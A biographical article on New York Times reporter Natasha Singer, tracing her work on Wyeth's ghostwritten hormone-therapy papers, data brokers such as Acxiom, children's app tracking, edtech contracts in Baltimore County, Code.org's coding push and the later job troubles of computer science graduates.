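# Natasha Singer: New York Times reporter on technology, privacy and schools

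## Early career and health reporting, to 2011

Natasha Singer is a technology reporter for *The New York Times*. She has covered technology in schools for more than a decade, according to a biography from the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2026). W. W. Norton published her book on the subject, *Coding Kids*, in September 2026. Much of her current work concerns edtech and student data. Edtech is the hardware, software and online services that companies sell or give to schools for teaching and administration. Student data is the information that schools and their technology suppliers collect about pupils, from grades to records of what a child does in an app.

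Singer spent years covering fashion, beauty and medicine before she turned to schools. *Natasha Singer*, a profile from the research institute Data & Society, where she was an affiliate, describes a project to classify student data by type and by primary and secondary uses, and then to trace how people analyze the data, where they pass it on and what comes of the analysis.

### Magazines, Moscow and the beauty beat

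Singer is from Boston. She took a degree in comparative literature at Brown University and a master's in creative writing at Boston University, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's biography, *Natasha Singer*. In *Natasha Singer Details Tech’s Grip on Public Schools*, she told Justin Hendrix (2026) that she grew up among educators, in a household that valued a good question. She said she learned there to question assumptions and to think about how hierarchies of power affect society, and that this "definitely informs my reporting."

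Early in her career, she worked in Russia as Moscow bureau chief of the New York-based Jewish newspaper *The Forward*, editor-at-large of Russian *Vogue*, and a correspondent for the fashion trade paper *Women's Wear Daily*. She was also health and beauty editor at the fashion magazine *W* and wrote about the environment and biodiversity as a correspondent for *Outside*.

The October 2002 issue of Outside (2002) carried "These Pants Saved My Life," Singer's report from the Carhartt Ball, an annual party in the small Alaskan town of Talkeetna in honor of the work clothes brand. Guests told stories of trousers and coveralls that had got them out of danger. *Jay Stowe*, a later page on Outside's site, calls the article one of the magazine's most-loved features and places it early in her career.

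The *Times* hired Singer in 2005 to develop Skin Deep, a column in its Thursday Styles section, and to cover what WPR calls "the beauty industrial complex." Covering the industry meant going beyond the product reviews that beauty pages often run to ask who makes the products and how they are sold. Singer had been a beauty editor and trade correspondent, so she would have known the business from the inside.

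She later moved to the Business section to report on drug companies and medical ethics. Makers of prescription drugs have to persuade doctors before they can reach patients, and Singer's best-documented health investigation was about how one company got its message into the medical journals that doctors read.

### The hormone therapy papers

On August 5, 2009, the *Times* ran a front-page story by Singer about Wyeth, a drug company now owned by Pfizer, and two of its hormone drugs for menopausal women, Premarin and Prempro. Ghostwriters paid by Wyeth had played a major part in 26 papers favoring hormone therapy that scientific journals published between 1998 and 2005. The National Center for Health Research's *Ghostbusting* lists Singer as the story's sole author.

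A medical ghostwriter drafts a paper that is published under someone else's name, usually a doctor's or professor's, without readers knowing who wrote it. Many researchers use paid editors, and some papers thank them openly. *Spooky medicine*, an August 2009 Scientific American article on Singer's findings, distinguished such editing from the work of Wyeth's writers, who shaped the articles from start to finish.

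Wyeth had reason to want good publicity for these drugs, because in the 1970s doctors had come to fear that Premarin, which consists of estrogens, caused cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the womb. Wyeth responded by combining it with a second hormone in Prempro. The Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009) retells from Singer's story how Wyeth hired DesignWrite, a firm in Princeton, New Jersey, around 1997 to help build a body of evidence in research journals for the benefits of hormone therapy in treating hot flashes and other complaints. The two-year plan included 30 articles.

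DesignWrite's staff drafted articles to fit a publication plan, and Wyeth's strategy included recruiting academics to serve as authors. Academics who agreed put their names on the articles, which appeared in journals as their own work. In a column about doctors' misconduct, the Center for Health Journalism singled out one of these academics from Singer's reporting, the gynecologist Gloria Bachmann, who it said "leapt at the chance" to sign an article she had not written. That wording is harsher than the signature alone warrants.

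Singer reported that the articles' true authorship was hidden and that the articles stressed the benefits of the drugs and played down the risks. These are separate charges, because a paid writer can produce an accurate paper, and a professor can check a draft line by line and stand behind it. The fullest support for the charge of slant came a year later, when Adriane Fugh-Berman, a doctor at Georgetown University Medical Center, published an analysis of the company's documents in *PLoS Medicine*.

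PLOS's *Ghostwriting Overpromoted HRT*, the publisher's summary of that analysis, sets out what Fugh-Berman found in the articles (HRT is hormone replacement therapy):

- They promoted the drugs for uses that nobody had proved, among them the prevention of dementia, Parkinson's disease and loss of vision.
- They played down harms, including a risk of breast cancer that researchers were beginning to recognize.
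- They defended a benefit to the heart and blood vessels for which there was no evidence.
- They put competing treatments in a bad light.

The unproven uses matter legally as well as medically. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but the law restricts how far its maker can advertise it for those purposes. Doctors do not read a professor's journal article as an advertisement.

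Fugh-Berman's analysis concerned reviews and commentaries, some of them in journal supplements, rather than reports of new experiments. A review gives the author's judgment of other people's studies instead of new trial data that a skeptical reader can examine, so its value depends in large part on whose name is on it. When enough reviews appear under different names, they look like independent agreement, a result that Sheldon Rampton called "an illusion of consensus" in *Ghosts Selling Drugs*.

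The illusion lasted until 2002, when the Women's Health Initiative, a large federal study of women past menopause, found higher risks of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke among those taking the hormones. Journals kept publishing the papers on Singer's list until 2005, three years after those findings should have ended the program.

It is harder to say how much the papers increased sales. *The Ghostwriters, the Doctors and the NIH*, from the women's health organization Our Bodies Ourselves, calls it "no coincidence" that revenue from Premarin and Prempro climbed to nearly $2 billion in 2001, and notes that use began to fall in 2002. The federal study is an obvious cause of the fall, but the rise could have had several causes, since drug companies also advertise and send sales representatives to doctors' offices. The dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. Wyeth presumably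 expected the articles to help, since it paid for them.

### How the documents came out

Singer relied on court documents rather than an insider. Women who had developed breast cancer while taking the hormones were suing Wyeth, and their lawyers found the ghostwriting documents during the litigation. The documents were under seal, so *PLoS Medicine* and the *Times* intervened in the federal case, arguing that ghostwriting undermines public health and that the public should be able to see the evidence. They won, and in July 2009 some 1,500 e-mails, contracts and other documents became public. Singer's front-page story followed within weeks.

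The e-mails and contracts from the time are strong evidence because they show what people arranged before they had any reason to defend it. But Ewen Callaway's *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry* reported in September 2010 that many thousands more documents remained sealed, in lawsuits that by then involved more than 14,000 women. The count of 26 articles therefore includes only those the released files could establish, and the true number may be higher.

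Our Bodies Ourselves credits Singer with breaking the Wyeth story and praises a follow-up she wrote. But Charles Ornstein, then at the *Dallas Morning News*, had already reported in 1999 on Wyeth's ghostwritten articles supporting fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs withdrawn from the market because it was dangerous. The Center for Health Journalism's *Exorcise the ghosts that have been haunting research journals* notes this earlier reporting and says the scale of the effort was what was new in 2009. Twenty-six ghostwritten articles over seven years look like a routine marketing method rather than a lapse by one professor and one careless journal.

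An archive of drug industry documents added the files to its collection. According to PLOS Medicine, one consequence was a university investigation that grew out of people searching the files. Journals were meanwhile tightening their rules on authors' ties to drug companies. Those rules would not have exposed DesignWrite's role, because an author can declare every payment and still not mention who wrote the paper. The National Center for Health Research expected the next fight to be over disclosing all contributors.

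Singer then moved to the Sunday Business section, where she covered the consumer data industry in the series "You for Sale." She still drew on her drug industry reporting in 2026, when she compared technology companies' training for teachers with the seminars drug companies held for doctors.

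## Consumer data and children's privacy, from 2012

Singer wrote about tracking before her series "You for Sale." *Shoppers Who Can't Have Secrets* (Singer, 2010) described store cameras that could follow a customer from the door to the checkout, and web coupons with bar codes that could reveal to a retailer which search terms the customer had used to find them. The series covered data brokers, companies that gather personal details from many sources and sell them, usually without dealing directly with the people they describe.

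She also wrote a *Times* column, called Slipstream in 2012 and later Technophoria, which Data & Society describes as running monthly in the Sunday Business section. In *Acxiom Consumer Data, Often Unavailable to Consumers* (July 2012), she introduced herself as a former pharmaceuticals industry reporter. The two beats were similar in that Wyeth's ghostwriters and the data brokers both worked for companies that wanted to influence people, most of whom were unaware of the ghostwriters or brokers.

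### How a data broker works

*You for Sale* (Singer, 2012), which the *Times* published on June 16, profiled the Acxiom Corporation of Little Rock, Arkansas. Few consumers had heard of Acxiom, though analysts said it had the world's largest commercial database about them. It began in 1969, when a businessman named Charles Ward used a single computer and public phone books to compile mailing lists, partly to help the Democratic Party reach voters. By 2012 it ran more than 23,000 servers, and its executives had said it held about 1,500 data points on each of 500 million people worldwide. Its latest annual profit at the time was $77 million, on sales of $1.13 billion.

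Acxiom started with material it could legally collect, such as public records, consumer surveys and purchases. *A Data Broker Offers a Peek Behind the Curtain*, a later article by Singer, also lists warranty registrations and voter files. A single record is worth little, since a warranty card might show only that someone owns a dishwasher. Acxiom made each record valuable by linking it to everything else it held on the same person.

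To do that, Acxiom had to recognize the person each time. It sold stores a system in which the clerk took a customer's name from a check or credit card and asked only for a ZIP code or telephone number. Acxiom said it could then identify the shopper within a 10 percent margin of error. In its fact sheet, it warned stores that asking outright for a name and address meant "losing customers who feel that you're invading their privacy." Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a nonprofit group, said the system circumvented people's privacy concerns. Jennifer Barrett Glasgow, Acxiom's chief privacy officer, called it "standard practice" among retailers and said the company encouraged its clients to report customers who wanted to opt out.

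After Acxiom had joined the records, its PersonicX system put each consumer into one of 70 socioeconomic clusters. Singer explained how the clusters were used through Scott Hughes, a character Acxiom had invented for a 2010 presentation to investors. Hughes follows a link from Facebook to an electronics store and looks at a printer without buying it. The next morning he sees an ad for the printer while reading baseball news. Acxiom has classed him as a "savvy single," a type that responds to free shipping, so when he returns to the store's site that evening he gets free shipping and a $10 rebate, and he buys the printer. The presentation shows what Acxiom was promising, but because the company made up the example, it is not evidence of how often the method worked.

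Brokers also ranked people as sales prospects. Those at the top regularly got deals and discounts, and the industry's slang for those at the bottom was "waste." Missing a vacation offer does little harm, but Pam Dixon, of the World Privacy Forum, was more concerned about people missing promotions for higher education and health services, because they could not object to offers they never saw.

Finally, a company could buy hundreds of details from Acxiom's catalog to add to its own customer list, including household income, the size of a home loan and whether a family was concerned about diabetes. The catalog also had categories for "Gaming-Casino," "Money Seekers" and race. Barrett Glasgow said in an e-mail that clients used the racial data to engage communities "for marketing purposes." Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham, called this ethnic profiling and pointed out that the coding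 might also be wrong.

Acxiom's executives declined interviews for the profile, so Singer worked largely from the company's catalog, its marketing and investor materials, and interviews with analysts and critics. She also tried to get her own file. A security expert at the *Times* first checked Acxiom's online request form and found that it sent Social Security numbers without encryption. Ashkan Soltani, an independent researcher, found the same problem. Acxiom blamed a broken link, which it fixed, and said no unauthorized person had accessed anything sent through the form.

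Singer applied anyway, with a $5 check. IAPP's *Consumer data for clients, not consumers* (2012) recounts from her July column that she eventually received a list of her past addresses, which she already knew. Barrett Glasgow explained that Acxiom kept its information in separate databases and did not "have a search-by-name capability." This is hard to reconcile with the store system, which started from a shopper's name, although that system may have used a different database.

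### The inquiries in Congress

According to WPR, "You for Sale" helped prompt "several congressional and federal investigations" and a student privacy law in California. The evidence is strongest for an inquiry by eight members of the House of Representatives, led by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Joe Barton, a Texas Republican. In late July 2012, they wrote to nine companies, including Acxiom, Epsilon, Equifax and Experian. They asked where each company had got its data since January 2009, what it sold and whether people could see, correct or delete their records. They also asked about children and teenagers.

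Singer reported on the inquiry herself; PIRG's *Privacy Hawks Demand Info From Data Brokers* names her as the writer of the *Times* story. That story, *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Data Brokers* (2012), said the Acxiom article had prompted the lawmakers' letter. The *Times* had an interest in saying this, but the letter supports its account. In the letter, which The Internet Patrol reprinted in full, the lawmakers cited the article by title and date, copied its list of the traits that brokers record, and repeated the passage about "waste." Edward Markey's office also cited the article in the press release that accompanied the letters, *Multi-billion dollar industry practices may have long-term impact on access to education*.

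The lawmakers made their inquiries as a privacy caucus, which Hunton's *Congress investigates data brokers' use of consumer information* describes as an ad hoc group that could not hold formal hearings or compel anyone to produce documents. All nine companies answered, but the lawmakers said they had got "only a glimpse" of the industry. *Lawmakers release information about how data brokers handle consumers' personal information*, from Edward Markey's office, summarizes the replies. Every company except Acxiom denied being a data broker. The companies gave little explanation of the difference between facts they had collected, such as a person's sex, and conclusions they had drawn, such as an interest in losing weight. Acxiom disclosed that, of the 190 million people on whom it held records, as few as 77 a year had asked to see their information.

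The ACLU found Acxiom's response the most thorough of the nine, though it also saw "defensive propaganda" in it. The industry's trade association, the Direct Marketing Association, replied separately in *DMA Responds to Congressional Probe Aimed at Marketing Data* (2012), which stressed the benefits of data-driven marketing for consumers and companies. Singer also covered the site Acxiom later opened, where people could see some of their data, correct it, suppress parts of it or opt out.

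Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia took up the subject next, telling an industry representative, "We have the feeling people are getting scammed or screwed." AdExchanger's *Sen. Jay Rockefeller puts Acxiom, Epsilon and Experian on notice* (2013) traces the congressional interest to two *Times* articles: Singer's profile and an earlier report that the retailer Target had worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant. That explanation comes from the trade publication rather than from the senator.

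The claim is weakest for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices. It had been investigating more than a dozen data compilers since 2010 and had called for more openness from brokers before the Acxiom profile appeared in 2012. The series may have influenced the commission's later actions, but it cannot have started that investigation.

### Student data and the California law

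Singer began asking the same questions about schools in 2013. In June, she wrote about weak data security in classroom software, a problem similar to the one with Acxiom's form. In December, she wrote about schools' use of web services and the risks to pupils' data, covering Fordham Law School research that found serious deficiencies in how most school districts' contracts with cloud companies protected student information.

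*Groundbreaking Bill Would Help Protect Students' Personal Information* (2014), a letter from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media supporting the California law, listed student data that included grades, online searches, health information, disciplinary records, and even what pupils chose in the cafeteria and whether they took the bus. In 2015, Singer became a fellow at Data & Society and wrote about Clever, a service free to schools that let them send student information to other companies' apps with a click.

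Her project at Data & Society was to classify student data from prekindergarten to twelfth grade. Like the Acxiom profile, it followed personal details from collection to use. Its most relevant distinction here is between primary and secondary uses. A school needs a pupil's reading scores to teach reading, which is a primary use, but a company that holds the scores might also use them to develop a product or choose an advertisement, which are secondary uses.

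California had by then passed a law against some of the secondary uses, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (*SB 1177*), which the governor signed on September 29, 2014. It prohibits companies that run online services for schools from selling pupils' personal information, building commercial profiles from it or using it to target advertising. They must also keep the information reasonably secure and delete it when a school asks. According to the law firm AALRR, legislators were concerned that the main federal student records law bound schools but could not be enforced against the private companies that received their data.

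WPR credits "You for Sale" with helping to bring about this law, but the documents show only that Singer's reporting gave the law's supporters some of their evidence. *California Law Stops the Sale of Student Information* (2014) reports that Darrell Steinberg, the state senator who introduced the bill, explained it by the growing use of technology in classrooms and the threat to pupils' privacy. Common Sense Media, which "pushed hard" for the bill according to Government Technology's *California Legislature Passes Bill to Protect K-12 Students' Online Data*, cited both of Singer's 2013 articles on schools in the footnotes of a letter to the governor, alongside reporting by *Politico* and *Education Week*. But those articles were not about data brokers, and the letter was sent after both chambers had passed the bill unanimously. The documents don't show whether her reporting changed any legislator's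 mind.

Dozens of states have since followed the example of California's law, but The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026) reported that exceptions in the state's privacy laws still let many companies package and sell students' information. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) reports only one public enforcement action in a decade. AB 1159, which the group sponsored, lets students and parents enforce their rights directly. It also bars companies from training generative AI on identifiable student data, and extends protection to college students from July 2027.

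### Children's games

In 2018 Singer worked on two investigations with Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, Aaron Krolik and Michael H. Keller. The first, *How Game Apps That Captivate Kids Have Been Collecting Their Data*, appeared on September 12. The reporters tested 20 children's apps, ten on Google's Android system and ten on Apple's iOS, to see what the apps sent to other companies.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 forbids apps for children under 13 from collecting names, locations or codes for targeted advertising without a parent's verifiable permission. Six of the Android apps shared data such as precise location, internet addresses or tracking codes in ways that might break this law. Five of the iOS apps sent tracking codes to outside companies in questionable ways. The reporters wrote "might" because the law allows some uses of the same codes, such as limiting how often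 an ad appears.

The *Times* tested 20 apps, too few to show how common the problem was, and the reporters had deliberately included some that academic researchers had already flagged. Those researchers had examined nearly 6,000 free Android apps for children and found that more than half shared tracking codes, while 5 percent collected location or contact details without a parent's permission. The *Times* added a comparison with Apple and checked whether the flagged apps had improved.

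One of the flagged companies was Tiny Lab Productions, the Lithuanian maker of Fun Kid Racing. The game asked for the player's birth year, but the list opened between 2000 and 2001, so a small child who tapped straight through would count as a teenager. Tiny Lab could ask for ages only because it described its games as for families. An app aimed at children may not track any user for advertising without a parent's consent, whatever age the user enters. New Mexico's attorney general rejected Tiny Lab's description and, the day before the article appeared, sued the company along with Google, Twitter and other advertising businesses. The complaint, *New Mexico v. Tiny Lab Productions* (2018), listed titles such as *Baby Toilet Race: Cleanup Fun*.

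The researchers warned Google in June about 84 Tiny Lab apps. In July a Google manager replied that the apps did not break the law, and in August the company told Tiny Lab to relabel some of them. After the *Times* made inquiries in September, Google removed all of Tiny Lab's apps from its store and said that its earlier e-mails had been mistaken.

Jonas Abromaitis, Tiny Lab's founder, told the reporters, "We thought we were doing everything the right way." Twitter said it had suspended the company from its ad platform a year earlier. Indigo Kids, whose *Masha and the Bear* game also sent out precise locations, said that third parties had collected the data and that it was not responsible. Apple said developers had to follow strict guidelines on tracking in children's apps.

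### Phone locations

The same four reporters published the second investigation, The New York Times' *Your apps know where you were last night*, on December 10, 2018. They obtained a sample of location data that one company had gathered in 2017 from more than a million phones in the New York area. The data was accurate to within a few yards, and some phones had reported their position more than 14,000 times in a day. Ordinary mapping software could not handle so much data quickly, so a *Times* journalist built a program for it, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Your Apps Know Where You Were Last Night*.

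The records contained no names. In their defense, companies told the *Times* that they were interested in patterns rather than identities, and that users had agreed to share their location. The reporters tested the records' anonymity by identifying the owner of one phone. It left a house in upstate New York at 7 a.m. each school day and went to a middle school 14 miles away. Only one person made that trip, a math teacher named Lisa Magrin. With her permission, the reporters looked at the rest of her data and could follow her to a dermatologist's office and a former boyfriend's home.

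To test the claim that users had consented, the team compared the apps' disclosures to users with the data the apps sent. An app might request a user's location to provide traffic information, but disclose the sale of that data only in a vague line in its privacy policy. The team tested 20 apps, interviewed more than 50 people and identified at least 75 companies that received precise locations.

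Valentino-DeVries explained the limits of this work when she answered readers' questions online for The New York Times. The tests could detect an app sending data directly from a phone to another company, but not an app maker selling the data later from its own servers, so the team could not give readers a complete list of apps to avoid. The team also had not found anyone using the data to stalk a person. When one reader objected that the paper tracked its own readers, she replied that the team had tested the *Times* app, which sent advertising companies an approximate location based on the internet address, but not a precise one. Others in the industry complained that the findings were already known. A month after publication, Los Angeles sued two companies featured prominently in the article, the Weather Channel and IBM, which had bought the channel's apps.

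### YouTube and Meta

Singer later covered Google's 2019 agreement to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had tracked children for advertising without their parents' consent. She also followed the states' cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

The states took Meta to trial before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about social media's harm to mental health while trying to hook children on its platforms, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. The two sides settled during the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported on August 26 that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle 47 states' claims and add child-safety measures to both platforms. But *Meta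 agrees to settle social media addiction case* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) puts the sum at up to $16.8 billion, and Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts it at up to $17.1 billion.

### Awards

The staff of the *Times* won the George Polk Award for National Reporting for its 2018 coverage of technology companies. Long Island University's *Past George Polk Award Winners* says the coverage showed how social media giants "promulgated hatemongering and misinformation to maximize profits." The staff, with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr of *The Observer* in London, was also a finalist for the 2019 Pulitzer Prize in National Reporting, which *The Wall Street Journal* won. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times, with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr* says the entry covered the spread of misinformation and the failure of Facebook and other companies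 to protect consumer privacy, which led to Cambridge Analytica's theft of 50 million people's information.

Both were team honors, and neither citation mentions children's games or phone locations. The Pulitzer entry had eight pieces from 2018, none dated September 12 or December 10. The location investigation was a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards for innovation in investigative journalism by a large newsroom. That honor also went to the team, and WPR's biography of Singer lists no individual prize.

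## Technology companies in schools, 2017 to 2025

By 2017 Singer had been writing for four years about how school software used pupils' data. That year she turned to how technology companies had got into schools, in a series of *Times* articles on Apple, Microsoft, Google, the coding nonprofit Code.org and the tech billionaires who pay for school reform.

In an account quoted by Talking Biz News, Singer said her editors asked her to look more at the technology industry's efforts to remake public schools than at how technology was changing teaching, because she was a technology reporter in the Business section. Over two years she interviewed several hundred people, including teachers, parents, superintendents and billionaires, and visited schools in California, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New York.

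Several companies also gave her access. Microsoft let her follow a group of teachers around its headquarters while they learned to use products such as Skype in class. At Apple Camp she interviewed children who were programming a robot to get through a maze. These visits were useful for studying how companies win over schools, but much less useful for finding out whether pupils learned more, which her editors had not asked her to do.

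### Google and the Chromebook

Google started by offering schools and universities Gmail, Docs and other programs for free in the early 2000s, when they were paying a lot for e-mail and similar systems. In Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools*, an interview about her book *Coding Kids*, Singer said that universities moved tens of thousands of students to Google overnight and that big school districts such as Chicago followed. Google then released the Chromebook, a cheap, sturdy laptop that runs Google's operating system and stores pupils' work online.

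Chromebooks' share of the school market for laptops, tablets and other mobile devices rose from less than 1 percent in 2012 to 58 percent by 2016, according to figures that *How Google won the education market* (Jacobs, 2017) took from Singer's front-page article of May 2017. Apple and Microsoft had been selling to district officials, while Google went to the teachers. It set up dozens of online groups where they could swap ideas, offered them credentials with titles such as Certified Innovator, and got them to test its products and recommend them to colleagues. Wyeth had also relied on the credibility of respected professionals, but Google's teachers spoke for themselves about products they used.

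Schools pay for the laptops and for software to manage them, which Singer put at perhaps $12 per child per year. She thinks the companies gain more later, because a child who grows up with Google's, Apple's or Microsoft's programs may keep using them for life.

In the 2017 article, Singer also wrote that Google was helping to "drive a philosophical change in public education," away from traditional academic knowledge and toward skills such as teamwork. Her evidence included a speech in which Jonathan Rochelle, the director of Google's education apps group, said he didn't know why his children were learning the quadratic equation or why they couldn't ask Google for the answer.

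Colvin, an education policy analyst and former journalist, thought this was far too little to support the claim. He pointed out that the article opened with sixth graders writing essays, which is ordinary schoolwork even on a Chromebook, and that state standards already called for pupils to apply knowledge as well as memorize it. Jacobs, who had been visiting schools, wasn't sure she saw the change either. She thought Google had simply made a very good product.

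A *Times* spokesperson answered Colvin that the article drew on extensive school visits and more than 70 interviews over the better part of a year, but Colvin's complaint was about what this reporting had found. The market figures show that Google won the schools' business, but an executive's remark about algebra does not show that the company changed what schools taught. Colvin was less convincing about advertising. The article had raised the possibility that Google would use data from the school apps to target pupils after they graduated, and he called this a "phantom worry" mainly because he believed the company's denial.

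Some schools came to regret how much they had relied on laptops. McPherson Middle School in Kansas gave its pupils Chromebooks to take home in 2016, then found they were spending a lot of time on YouTube and video games. It took the laptops back and now keeps them on carts until a teacher needs them for an assignment. Singer called this "Chromebook remorse" in PBS News' *Technology is reshaping education. But is it helping students learn?* (2026). The school still teaches with computers, and she watched a class there programming on the same Chromebooks.

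### Baltimore County

Singer and Danielle Ivory wrote the last big investigation of 2017, about how companies reach the officials who decide what schools buy. Its main case was Baltimore County, Maryland. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages of the district's documents and interviewed dozens of people, according to Education Next.

The district had about 113,000 pupils. In 2014 its superintendent, Dallas Dance, began a program to give each of them a device, and the district awarded a $205 million contract for machines made by HP. Herold (2017), in *Baltimore County School Officials in Hot Water Over Ed-Tech Contracts*, summarized what the reporters found:

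- The district's own reviewers had ranked the HP device third of the four they considered.
- HP invited Dance to give a keynote address at a major conference soon after the award, and he appeared in one of its promotional videos.
- Daly, the reseller that held the contract, gave $30,000 to the district's education foundation.
- Dance made at least 65 out-of-state trips between 2014 and 2017 that involved the technology program or industry-funded groups. Organizations with tech company sponsors paid at least $13,000 of his travel and other costs.

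The article also described businesses, including the Education Research and Development Institute (ERDI), that charge technology companies for access to school leaders. Dance went to at least five ERDI events, and Verletta White, who succeeded him as interim superintendent, also took part in some. The *Baltimore Sun* reported that both had at first failed to disclose payments from ERDI.

The documents show that the superintendent was close to his suppliers while spending public money on their products. They do not prove that anyone bought the contract. The invitation to speak came after the award, and a district can have sound reasons, such as price, for passing over the device its reviewers liked best.

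Within days, a state senator, James Brochin, asked Maryland's education authorities to investigate every contract in the program, and four school board members requested an emergency session on possible ethics violations. In a follow-up article, *Legislator Targets Tech Perks in Baltimore County District*, Singer and Ivory (2017) quoted James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, who said school boards should look closely at anything involving trips to fancy hotels.

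Dance pleaded guilty to four counts of perjury the following March. Mitchell (2018) reported in *Former Baltimore County Chief Pleads Guilty to Perjury Tied to Kickbacks* that Dance had failed to disclose nearly $150,000 in consulting income. Most of it came from a company that won an $875,000 no-bid contract from the district within a year of his arrival, so the case was not mainly about the HP laptops.

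White's case was less serious. WEAA reported that an ethics panel upheld two of six allegations against her. The panel found that she had not disclosed her ERDI fees and had accepted pay for taking part in a program as a school official. It noted that the shortened instructions on the disclosure form differed from the full ones, which did require officials to report consulting.

### Code.org and the push for coding

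Singer's series also looked at what schools taught. *The Silicon Valley billionaires remaking America's schools* (Singer, June 2017) examined the hands-on role of tech moguls in education, which the Stanford education historian Larry Cuban called "almost monopolistic." Her article on Code.org followed within weeks.

Around 2011 and 2012, technology executives complained that they could not find enough software engineers and blamed public schools for not teaching computer science. At first they lobbied lawmakers. Hadi Partovi, a former Microsoft manager and early investor in Facebook and Uber, appealed directly to children. In 2013, he and his brother Ali launched Code.org with a six-minute video in which Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and others presented coding as a "new superpower." By mid-2017, the video had more than 13.6 million views.

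According to Singer's figures, cited in Physics Today's *Reporters examine the push for coding in school curricula* (2017), more than 100 million students worldwide had tried Code.org's free introductory lessons, called Hour of Code, and the organization had trained more than 57,000 teachers. It had raised over $60 million, with Microsoft, Google and Facebook among the largest donors.

Code.org also tried to influence state governments, and two dozen states had changed their education policies and laws by then. Singer found the industry's interests written openly into some of the legislation, including an Idaho law that required computer science teaching to "be driven by the needs of industry." Education researchers had warned that such a law could push schools to teach the programming languages certain companies wanted instead of problem-solving skills that pupils could use all their lives.

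Singer acknowledged that the National Science Foundation, education experts and the industry had been calling for more computer science for years before Code.org's campaign. The subject spread fast once the campaign was under way. By about 2020, 37 states had standards for computer science and 20 required every high school to offer it, according to Education Next's *Computer Science for All?*. About 186,000 students took Advanced Placement computer science exams that year, nine times as many as in 2010.

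Researchers in California found that computer science courses had grown there at the expense of social studies, English, foreign languages and the arts. Cuban saw no reason to teach coding to children who did not want to be programmers. Some of the movement's supporters admitted that in the early years they had overemphasized training future programmers.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has been defending the industry's role in computer science education to Singer for about ten years. He told her that companies and philanthropists had stepped in because public schools had failed to teach a modern subject. He agreed it would be better if the schools could do it alone, but asked her to consider where computer science would be if the industry had done nothing.

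Singer thinks computer science belongs in schools, and that the industry's money did much to get it there. But she objects that the industry, through its funding, also decided which new subject got the attention. Her example is data science, which would teach pupils to judge a statistic in the news or a claim in a scientific paper, but which no trillion-dollar company was promoting. Smith said schools needed the other new subjects too.

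### The graduates

The children who had watched the video were finishing college by 2025. That August, Singer reported on computer science graduates who could not find work in their field, including one whose only interview had been with the fast-food chain Chipotle. Singer had spent months talking to these graduates, many of whom were back in their childhood bedrooms. One told her that, since first grade, practically every adult had said, "Just learn to code and you'll be set for life."

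She discussed the story again in September on the *Times* podcast *The Daily*. In *Big Tech Told Kids to Code. The Jobs Didn't Follow*, the Slashdot contributor theodp quotes her as saying on the podcast that Silicon Valley had offered programming as a "golden ticket" to a well-paid, high-status job, and that the promise had broken down.

Partovi accused the *Times* of picking anecdotes "to stoke populist fears about tech corporations and AI," GeekWire reported. He said that computer science graduates had the highest median wage of any major and the fifth-lowest rate of underemployment, meaning work in a job that does not require a degree. Dan Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, conceded that the job market was tighter than a few years earlier but said "the sky is not falling."

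Unemployment figures lend some support to both sides. Ngo (2025), in *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate of art history*, reported Federal Reserve Bank of New York data for 2023 that put unemployment among recent graduates at 6.1 percent in computer science, 7.5 percent in computer engineering and 3 percent in art history. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, reported that a year later the rates had risen to 7 percent in computer science and 7.8 percent in computer engineering, while the average for all recent graduates was 5.6 percent.

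Partovi replied in *No, AI Isn't Killing Computer Science. It's Making It Essential* that the comparison with art history was misleading, because 47 percent of art history graduates were underemployed. Graduates count as employed even if they work in jobs such as serving coffee. This is a good argument for a computer science degree, but a weaker answer to Singer, who was writing about young people who had been led to think a job was almost certain.

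It is harder to say how much of the trouble AI has caused. Singer attributed it both to layoffs at large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon and to those companies' enthusiasm for AI tools that write code. There were also many more graduates. The College Board found that students who took AP Computer Science Principles, one of the newer high school courses, were three times as likely to major in computer science as those who didn't, though some had presumably signed up because they already liked computers. If the coding campaign led more students to study computer science, it also increased competition for the jobs it had advertised.

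A *Washington Post* report of May 2026, *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), traced the difficulties of young graduates in general to causes older than AI. Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute described a "graduate glut," and economists said that higher borrowing costs and unpredictable federal policy had made employers wary of hiring beginners. Sigelman's group found that computer science graduates' prospects had clearly worsened but that they were still doing better than graduates in most other majors.

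The same report tracked graduates of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. Five technology companies hired about half of those who went straight to work in 2022, and the largest employers' share had dropped below 32 percent by 2025. Typical pay held steady at around $140,000, and more employers were hiring. But Carnegie Mellon has one of the country's best computer science schools, and Singer has noted that large technology companies recruit mostly from elite universities. Graduates of a small state college may well have had a harder time than Carnegie Mellon's.

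The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause of young graduates' trouble finding work, since hiring was weak across industries and the information sector employs only 2.3 percent of them. That is persuasive for young graduates as a whole, but it is weak evidence about programmers, whose work AI tools do most directly. A Stanford University analysis also found early signs that young workers were losing jobs to AI. AI seems to be a real cause of the graduates' trouble, though layoffs and a larger supply of programmers had already made the job market difficult.

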